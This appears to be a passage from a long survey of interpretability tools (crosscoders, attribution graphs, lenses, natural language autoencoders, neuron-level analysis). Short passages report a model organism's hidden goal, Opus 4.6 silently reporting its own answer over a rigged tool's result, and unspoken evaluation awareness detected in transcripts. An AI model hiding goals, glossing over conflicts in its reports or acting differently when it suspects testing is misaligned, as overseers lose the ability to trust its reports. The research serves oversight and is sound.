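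The team also added sets of features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, while the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking didn't identify the important features. But the two crosscoders did equally well with all their features, closing 78% of the gap near the start and 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. BatchTopK therefore made the labels more trustworthy without capturing more of the difference between the models.

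*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through a model's pretraining. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint would have different dictionaries, so researchers couldn't directly compare features across checkpoints.

### Cross-layer transcoders

The crosscoder paper also included early experiments with a combination of the two designs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this into a full method. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the MLP at that layer and all later ones:

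predicted MLP output at layer l = sum over layers k up to l of Dₖ→ₗ fₖ

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention layers but computes with features instead of neurons. For an 18-layer model, the best version had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. At equal size, cross-layer transcoders did better on this test than a separate transcoder for each layer.

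Cross-layer transcoders also make explanations shorter. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at layer 1. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. If the original model does this, the shorter explanation is wrong. Training encourages such shortcuts because one feature that writes to seven layers incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than seven features that write to one layer each.

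### An attribution graph, step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

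The researchers first run the model on the prompt and record its activations and attention patterns. They then build a version of the replacement model for this prompt alone. This version keeps the recorded attention patterns fixed and adds an "error node" for any part of an MLP's output that the features fail to reconstruct. It matches the original model exactly on this prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

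Everything that remains between one feature and the next is linear, so the researchers can split each feature's input into contributions. Each contribution is the source feature's strength times the weight of its connection to the target, including any path through the fixed attention. With invented numbers, the inputs to a feature that makes the model say "Austin" might look like this:

| Source | Strength × weight | Contribution |
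|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 × 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "say a capital" feature | 1 × 2 | 2.0 |
| "Dallas" feature, directly | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error node | | −0.4 |
| Total | | 5.1 |

In the graph, an arrow runs from each source to "say Austin". The same calculation gives the arrows into "Texas", "say a capital" and every other feature. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning program removes those with little influence on the answer. At the default settings in *Circuit Tracing*, it removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation.

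A person then looks at texts that activate each remaining feature, gives it a label, and groups features that play the same role. In the finished Dallas graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and the two paths meet at "say Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorized link.

The graph describes only the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the real model by suppressing the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

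### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Many of the failures involve attention, which the graphs treat as fixed. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to it. Anthropic researchers had already explained this behavior in small models in 2021. They found that certain attention heads attend to the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this case could be seen as a step backward. For multiple-choice questions, the graphs similarly show where the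 letter of the answer came from, but not how the model identified the right option.

Even when the graphs show a mechanism, they are more reliable across a few layers than across many. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. They also perturbed activations in both the original model and the replacement model. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

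### Inherited problems

Reconstruction error affects every tool in the family. It was about 11.5% for the largest cross-layer transcoder on the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235 active. These errors become the graph's error nodes, which sometimes hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

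Another problem is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. More features do help in other ways. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that larger SAEs learn new features as well as ones similar to those in smaller SAEs.

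In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general feature should cover. For example, a feature for American cities may not activate on New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. Anyone who relied on the general feature to detect American cities would miss those two.

Grouping features by hand makes splitting less of a problem in attribution graphs, but it takes time and probably loses information. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, address splitting during training. Smith and colleagues described them as a small change that had made substantial progress on absorption.

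### Shared dictionaries and code

Training a large dictionary is expensive, so published ones can save other researchers a lot of work. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, hundreds of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Chen and colleagues used it in their finetuning experiments. When Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind needed SAEs that worked better on chat data, they found that finetuning the Gemma Scope SAEs was about as good as training new ones from scratch.

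Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up features, steer models with them and draw attribution graphs. It hosts many dictionaries, including those from Dunefsky and Chlenski's *Transcoders Enable Fine-Grained Interpretable Circuit Analysis for Language Models*. Anthropic published advice on training cross-layer transcoders and the code for its interactive graph viewer. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski then released an open circuit-tracing library in 2025, and Goodfire published a replication.

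*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features and generated its graphs through Neuronpedia, so it could concentrate on automating the slowest remaining step, which was labeling and grouping features by hand. For the Dallas prompt, for example, a language model writes four or five variations with different content, which help show what each feature responds to. Ameisen and colleagues had tried automatic grouping, but none of their methods could handle every kind of group they needed.

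*ADAG* (2026) automates the same step with clustering and written descriptions. It tests this on questions like the Dallas one because two research groups had already found very similar two-step circuits by hand. One group used attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the other worked with the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, so this result may not have required an SAE-style dictionary.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models and includes transcoders as well as SAEs. By then, the company's interpretability team had made SAE research a lower priority.

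### Why Google DeepMind cut back

The disappointing probing results prompted the announcement in March 2025, but Smith and colleagues say those results alone wouldn't have been enough. Other groups had reported poor results for steering and for unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). Most of the successes against proper baselines involved simple or contrived tasks, such as detecting whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern used by programmers). The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses where they beat simpler methods.

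The team also doubted that SAEs were finding the model's "true" concepts. Weak activations often had no clear meaning, and features could fail to activate on examples they should have detected. It wasn't clear that a single correct set of concepts existed. Smith and colleagues also thought transcoders and crosscoders were unlikely to transform the field soon.

By the end of the year, Google DeepMind also blamed its own way of measuring progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision*, the team says it spent much of 2024 improving the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing how much error was acceptable or what a better score would make possible. It believes it would have progressed faster with practical tasks.

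The team still valued SAEs for discovery. SAEs and related tools had helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person, and that they sometimes plan ahead. SAEs had also helped reveal a hidden goal in a model organism. Smith and colleagues recommended understanding and fixing the known flaws, and finding more efficient ways to train acceptable SAEs. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, stayed involved in the subject and supervised the crosscoder study by Minder and colleagues, which came out the following month.

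Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the team's interpretation of the probing experiments. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize much better than ordinary probes. The experiments tested the hypothesis that classifiers improve when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. He also argued that if a method that doesn't use interpretability performs best, people should lower their expectations of interpretability as a whole, not only of SAEs.

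Marks considered a different kind of task, such as fixing a classifier that relies on gender to predict people's jobs when no dataset separates the two. With an SAE, a person can find the features related to gender and remove them. Few other methods can do this without labeled examples. But Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well in his test case, which made the SAE's success less impressive.

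The Google DeepMind side replied that their view rested on many results, and that harmful intent is exactly the kind of thing a useful tool should detect. One team member compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which find useful groups in data without revealing its one true structure. He liked Anthropic's work on cross-layer transcoders partly because the researchers accepted this limitation. Marks largely agreed and said he had been treating SAEs as "fancy clustering" all along. He thought the people who most needed to change their minds were those who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents.

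Marks is right that the probing results don't show how well an SAE breaks activations down into concepts, even if they count against SAEs as classifiers. Discovery is the use that both sides still defend, but it also needs to be compared with simpler methods. In an exercise where teams had to find a model's hidden goal, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

### How the family does on the four tests

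This family has the best record of artifact reuse so far. Other groups finetune, test and build on Gemma Scope and the public transcoders, though the trained weights work only with the model and layers they were made for. Later tools in the family just as clearly inherit designs from earlier ones. Ameisen and colleagues say their method for building graphs is essentially the one from the 2024 transcoder paper, extended to features that write to several layers.

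Researchers apply lessons from earlier tools less consistently. They knew about shrinkage in SAEs before the first crosscoders came out, but those crosscoders still used the type of penalty that causes it. About six months later, Minder and colleagues adapted both their test and their repair from earlier SAE work. Researchers also kept trying to improve dictionaries' reconstruction scores long after it had become unclear what those scores meant.

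The family has made two capability gains. The BatchTopK repair changed one borrowed part of the crosscoder, and the same ranking of features then began to identify the ones that mattered. Cross-layer transcoders matched the original model more often than separate transcoders did. Both gains make the tools better at describing models. The family's record is much weaker on practical tasks with good baselines, and the neuron-based version of the Dallas circuit raises the question of how much the compute-intensive dictionaries added.

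Ameisen and colleagues hope for a "flywheel" in which discoveries about models inspire better tools, which then lead to more discoveries. The pace of work in 2024 and 2025 looks a little like that. The crosscoder came four months after the transcoder paper, and attribution graphs on a production model came five months after that. However, Anthropic did most of this work and had to train new dictionaries at each stage. The better evidence that tools build on one another comes from outside the company, where published dictionaries and graph software let other researchers start on the labeling problem without first building their own.

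## Tools that put a model's internal states into words

Even with a published dictionary, someone has to work out what each SAE feature means. Lenses and activation verbalizers skip that step by turning activations directly into text.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

A language model's last step is to normalize the residual stream and multiply it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score for every token. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied this step to earlier layers:

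logit lens(h) = U · norm(h)

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and U is the unembedding. On GPT-2, the results often looked like rough versions of the model's final prediction. For example, after "GPT-3, an", middle layers gave "enormous" and "massive", while the next word in the real text was "autoregressive". The method can work because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the layers tend to represent things in similar ways.

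It was much less reliable on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for two of them the top guess in more than half the layers was often just the input token. On a third, the logit lens strongly favored some tokens compared with the model's final output. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer:

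tuned lens(h) = U · norm(Ah + b)

The constants b approximate what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix A corrects for differences in how layers represent the same thing. Training adjusts both until the lens's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible. This reduced the bias and made the predictions more accurate.

Belrose and colleagues drew on earlier work on probes when they built the tuned lens. Hewitt and Liang had warned that a probe can learn things from its labels that the model never learned, so Belrose's team trained the lens on the model's own output instead of labels. They also extended amnesic probing to find the directions the lens relied on most. When they ablated these directions in the model itself, the directions tended to matter to the model too.

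### The Jacobian lens

Training a lens to match the final output is a drawback for anyone who wants to see the steps that lead to it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore measured what a small change in an activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text:

J = average over prompts and positions of ∂(final-layer stream at t′) / ∂(h at t), for t′ ≥ t

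Jacobian lens(h) = U · norm(Jh)

The derivative is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final layer changes with each number in h. Averaging it separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one context. Suppose that strengthening a direction slightly changes the later scores for two words by these invented amounts:

| Context | "Mars" | "red" |
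|---|---|---|
| Question about the planet's color | 1 | 2 |
| Article about space missions | 2 | 0 |
| Page about Roman gods | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The first context alone would suggest that the direction means "red", but the average correctly suggests "Mars".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a question about the color of the fourth planet from the Sun, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments until more than halfway up the model. The tuned lens gave "red" from about two fifths of the way up and never had "Mars" as its top word. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the most steps every time and the tuned lens the fewest. On multi-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate step changed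 the model's output about twice as much as ablating the direction from either of the other lenses.

The ranking reversed, however, when the lenses were tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens did best and the Jacobian lens worst, so neither has fully replaced the other. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are tiny by current standards, so the Jacobian lens's advantage may only appear in larger ones.

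The Jacobian lens covers only a small part of what a model represents. It can't directly name concepts that take more than one token, and its output for roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically contained only 6–7% of the variance, but it had most of the influence on what the model said. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped in a different one. The new answer reached the model's top five in 59% of trials when they swapped the lens part, but in only 5% when they swapped the remainder.

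Anthropic asked an outside researcher to assess the work. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core findings held up on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer expects the lens to miss things and to produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses.

### Two improvements in three months

The Jacobian lens came out in July 2026, and the R-lens followed by August. It addresses the noise in early layers, which may come from errors that build up as derivatives pass back through many layers:

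R = the same average as J, with relevance propagation in place of ordinary derivatives

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that, in a question about the capital of sushi's country of origin, the new lens detected "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens didn't detect it until layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size. Its readable output suggests that the noise in the Jacobian lens's early-layer output came at least partly from the lens itself and not from a lack of content in those layers. As a rough check, the developers trained linear probes to estimate how early concepts were available. The R-lens came closer to the probes' layer than the Jacobian lens did, and for landmarks it detected the concept even earlier than the probes.

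In October, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey at Anthropic presented the J++ lens, which addresses noise from particular positions in the text. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, and combines them with learned weights:

J++ = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ + …

The R-lens's backward pass computes each Rᵢ. Suppose three clusters of equal size give estimates of 2, 2.2 and 30 for the same entry in the matrix. The plain average is 11.4, but a weighted average with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is 2.1. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words, and it can replace the Jacobian lens wherever that lens was used.

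Yan, Ding and colleagues at Alibaba had already reported a similar improvement in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026). They showed that a few pairs of positions account for most of the total size of the derivatives. Using only the top 10% to 20% of positions made the Jacobian lens much better at finding intermediate concepts, though Gurnee and colleagues had found no meaningful benefit from leaving out certain positions, such as the first few tokens.

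Researchers still disagree about why the lens works. Yan and colleagues argue that J approximates the best linear prediction of the model's later final-layer activations, and would equal it if activations followed a normal distribution. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that activations are far from normal, with a few values vastly larger than the rest. They show that the lens's response to a direction is a product:

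response = average size of effect × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

A direction with an effect of 10 but consistencies of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 1, while one with an effect of 4 and both consistencies at 0.9 scores about 3.2. The lens can therefore miss strong effects that vary between contexts. Ostrow and colleagues used this analysis to design a new family of Jacobian lenses, which pick up effects that vary from token to token at a chosen rate.

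Other people also use the lens as a finished tool. *Jacobian Lens* is a public collection of lenses made with Anthropic's released code. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens to put directions into words, and *U-Space* (2026) uses the averaged Jacobian to study where a model's uncertainty comes from.

### Models that describe activations

Barez and colleagues discuss lenses and verbalizers in the same chapter of their survey. A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can describe an activation in sentences, while a lens scores single tokens. Patchscopes, an early verbalizer, needs no training. Researchers insert an activation into a prompt that asks for an interpretation and let the model continue.

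LatentQA trains the model to answer questions about activations, using examples that pair activations with questions researchers can answer from the original text. For instance, if the text includes an instruction for an assistant to bring up quantum mechanics, the researchers can answer a question about what the assistant is trying to do. Activation oracles add a preliminary stage in which the model learns to reconstruct text from activations, which makes it better at answering questions.

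Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues introduced predictive concept decoders in December 2025. An encoder compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts, and a separate decoder answers questions from that list alone. The list resembles an SAE's sparse features, but *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* gives a different reason for sparsity, arguing that sparse features are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition.

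According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a weakness of all the trained versions is that they need examples for which researchers already know something about what the activation contains, and such examples cover only a narrow range of cases.

### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder doesn't need correct answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that researchers can't check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. They can check whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

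The verbalizer V receives an activation h and writes a text z. The reconstructor R sees only z and produces an estimate of h. Training minimizes:

loss = average of |h − R(z)|², where z is V's description of h

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text leads to a more accurate reconstruction. The researchers report the share of variance explained:

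variance explained = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 1 and the autoencoder gives 0.3, the score is 0.7.

This loss doesn't require readable text, and in early runs the verbalizer sometimes produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 write short notes on what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of various text snippets. They first trained both parts on these notes, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty also kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from normal language.

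The team trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested them on five tasks where it knew what information the activations should contain. Performance improved during training for all three, although some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. It had the lowest reconstruction scores but did best on four of the five tasks. Differences between the models make this hard to interpret, but it is another reason not to judge a tool by reconstruction alone. The results show that training helps, but they don't show that the method is uniquely useful, because a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks.

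### Can the descriptions be trusted?

A verbalizer has broad knowledge of the world and could write a plausible description with details that aren't in the activation. Given an activation that contains only "Korean royal history", it might name a particular king. The reconstruction loss may not prevent this, because naming the wrong king could still help the reconstructor identify the general topic. An SAE or a linear probe is far less able to add false details.

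The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. The descriptions were more reliable about themes than details. For example, when the model read a text about Korean historical records, one description falsely claimed that the text mentioned a specific source. Claims that reappeared at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

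Researchers can check those claims against the text, but they have no such answer key for what the model was "thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several indirect checks:

- They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.
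- They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits in a description of Opus 4.6 planning a rhyme. They reconstructed activations from the old and new descriptions and used the difference as a steering vector. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.
- The word "mouse" might simply have made "mouse" more likely, so in another experiment they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did with a random vector.

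Evidence from older tools also supported the descriptions. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and looked back at it instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original question. Across many texts, the descriptions also agreed well with SAE features, but they were often more specific, which makes agreement hard to score.

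The team also used steering vectors to test whether descriptions of a model's internal states could reveal unspoken evaluation awareness. Steering Opus 4.6 toward awareness made the descriptions mention evaluations more often, and steering it away had the opposite effect, even on tests where the model never brought up the subject. Without steering, more than 5% of transcripts had such descriptions in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those evaluations the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding conversations at Anthropic. The measure is useful for comparing tests but can't give the probability that the model thinks it is in one.

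These checks make the descriptions a good source of hypotheses, but individual claims still need confirmation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

### Did the autoencoder come from SAEs?

The two tools share a reconstruction objective and some researchers, including Subhash Kantamneni and Jack Lindsey. But the shared objective is weak evidence that one was built on the other, because autoencoders are much older than SAEs for language models.

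The method builds more directly on other verbalizers. Neuronpedia, which hosts versions of it for open models, names the papers behind LatentQA, activation oracles and predictive concept decoders as work that the method builds on. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, called a Consistency Lens, in 2023. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed nearly the same method and called it Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. The method also resembles an SAE, but it would probably have appeared without SAEs. They may have made the idea of reconstruction more familiar to Anthropic's team, and they were certainly useful for checking the results.

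A later proposal, Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, borrows more explicitly from the SAE family. It adapts the autoencoder into a "natural language transcoder", which is meant to explain what happens between two layers. The same change turned SAEs into transcoders, but Hao's version hasn't yet led to a proven tool.

### Verdict on the four tests

| | Artifact reuse | Design inheritance | Lesson inheritance | Capability gain |
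|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenses | strong: public code and ready-made lenses | strong: one map per layer, then the unembedding | strong: shared types of test and ablation checks | strong for finding intermediate steps |
| Verbalizers | yes: LatentQA's training data | strong from earlier verbalizers, weak from SAEs | yes: tests beyond reconstruction | yes for answering questions about activations |

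The R-lens changes only the backward pass, so the lenses' capability gain is unusually clear. For verbalizers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained Opus 4.6 to answer questions about activations using LatentQA's data. Starting from a natural language autoencoder worked better than starting from the plain model. But the preliminary training stage from activation oracles often worked about as well and took less compute, so the gain came from learning to read activations in general and didn't require the newest method. The autoencoder's best practical result is in audits by AI agents, where it helped find the cause of a model's misbehavior and SAEs did not.

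The lenses also provide the best sign of compounding so far. Three years passed between the logit lens and the tuned lens, and three more before the Jacobian lens, but the next two improvements took about three months. Both reused the existing design, and the R-lens developers could copy the style of Anthropic's tests instead of inventing their own. The lenses also need little data, since ten short prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform competing methods. However, researchers already had almost everything they needed to build the Jacobian lens in 2020, namely the logit lens and ordinary derivatives. It took them years to think of it, and the earlier tools don't seem to have sped that up.

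## The return to individual neurons

SAEs and natural language autoencoders both use a second network to interpret the one researchers want to understand. This seemed necessary because individual neurons looked uninterpretable. Since late 2025, researchers at three organizations have gone back to neurons and found them much easier to interpret than the field had believed. If they are right, the years spent on dictionary learning may have been unnecessary.

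### Why researchers gave up on neurons

One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, described a circuit that seemed to explain such neurons. In this circuit, a feature for cars appeared to spread across neurons that detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" across these neurons so that later ones could read it, and this became the original example of superposition.

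Later experiments showed that networks can store concepts this way. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tiny network that Anthropic trained to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons. Two neurons are enough to show the idea. Suppose five concepts have evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a pentagon, and each concept's score is the activations multiplied by its direction and added up:

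| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Concept 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only concept 1 is active | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Concepts 1 and 3 are active | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When concept 1 is active alone, it clearly has the highest score. When concepts 1 and 3 are both active, interference makes the network seem to represent concept 2. Neither neuron means much by itself, so anyone who wants to understand such a network has to find the five directions first, which is what SAEs were designed to do.

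In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Scores from that year supported this. Cammarata recounts that a rater scored neurons in Anthropic's one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work. A language model read texts along with a neuron's activations and wrote a description. A model then tried to predict the activations from the description alone. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

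Anthropic had also tried changing the network itself, using an activation function called SoLU that discouraged superposition but made models worse at predicting text. An extra normalization step restored performance, but Anthropic suspected that it did so partly by letting superposition back in through smaller activations, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the work. The 2026 studies may also miss superposition in smaller activations, since their best results are about strong ones.

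### Rereading the evidence

In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued that he and Olah had misread their own circuit. No later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing "car" in it. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure. He also thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports.

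Cammarata blames the apparent chaos in InceptionV1's late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. He trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. By his assessment, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, whereas almost none were in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, these versions should instead have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

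He explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can arise without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways this can happen, and the simplest needs only two neurons and two concepts. If "cat" is the direction (0.7, 0.7) and "car" is (0.7, −0.7), the first neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions don't interfere because they are at right angles. Neurons would still be the wrong units for studying such a network. So even if Cammarata is right about superposition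 in InceptionV1, returning to neurons requires separate evidence that they are good units in language models.

### Circuits of about 100 neurons

Arora and colleagues provided the best-controlled evidence with their search for the neurons that match verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank components by their estimated effect on this preference. They kept only the top-ranked ones, fixed the rest at their average activations, and measured the preference on 40 new pairs:

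faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with everything ablated) / (normal preference − preference with everything ablated)

If the normal preference is 5, the fully ablated model's is 1 and the circuit's is 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. The researchers also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should remove almost all of the preference if the circuit is complete.

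Arora and colleagues found that about 100 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons were enough to control the behavior. They got this result by making two changes to earlier methods. First, they used the neurons' own activations, whereas previous comparisons with SAE features had used the MLP's output, in which every number mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, which eliminated the slight advantage SAE features still had. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, since they are parts of the real model.

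The first change didn't require a new tool, so researchers could have tried it years earlier. Part of the case for dictionaries therefore rested on a weak baseline, as did the early case for SAE probes. The results also held when the researchers ranked components without using matched pairs of sentences. But a small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands, so the argument also depends on whether the neurons can be understood.

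### How many neurons have one job?

In newer language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the gate is open and the activation is about −5.7. The neuron then adds −5.7 times its fixed output vector to the stream. Strong activations can be positive or negative, and researchers call these the neuron's two poles.

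In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2–4%. These numbers depend heavily on how he counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines, which he treats as related to its main job. When he looked at strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures. He warns against taking any single score too seriously.

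Deciding what counts as related is a harder problem. With enough imagination, a person can connect almost any two concepts, and "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one family only because someone watched the neuron develop. A blind test would be more convincing. For example, raters could try to tell a neuron's real triggers from a set taken from several neurons. The 90% also can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, tools and standard of success have changed.

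### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed Cammarata's essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, most MLP neurons belong to small groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

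This makes it unlikely that weak activations account for most of the model's performance, which was the concern about SoLU. But a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large reduction in training compute, as it was with OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4.

The 7.8% figure also excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses and which the experiment left untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a new group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) included the shared expert's neurons and found that the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. When the group ranked all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12% were enough to stay within the same 2.9%.

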